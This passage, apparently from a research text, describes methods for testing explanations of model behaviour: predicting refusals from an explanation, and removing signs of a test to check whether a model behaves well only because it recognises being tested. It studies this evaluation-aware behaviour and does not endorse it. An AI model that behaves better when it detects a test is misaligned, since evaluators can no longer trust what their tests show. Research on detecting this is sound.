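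For refusals, researchers could give a predictor the explanation of one refusal and a list of rewritten requests, and ask which requests the model will answer. A second predictor would see only the requests, and the difference in accuracy between the two would measure what the explanation adds. Researchers can also use predictions to test explanations of behaviours whose cause annotators cannot label. For example, if an explanation implies that a model behaves well because it recognises a test, the model should behave worse once the signs of a test are removed. Researchers can check whether it does, but worse behaviour would not prove the explanation, because the signs might have influenced the model without it recognising a test.
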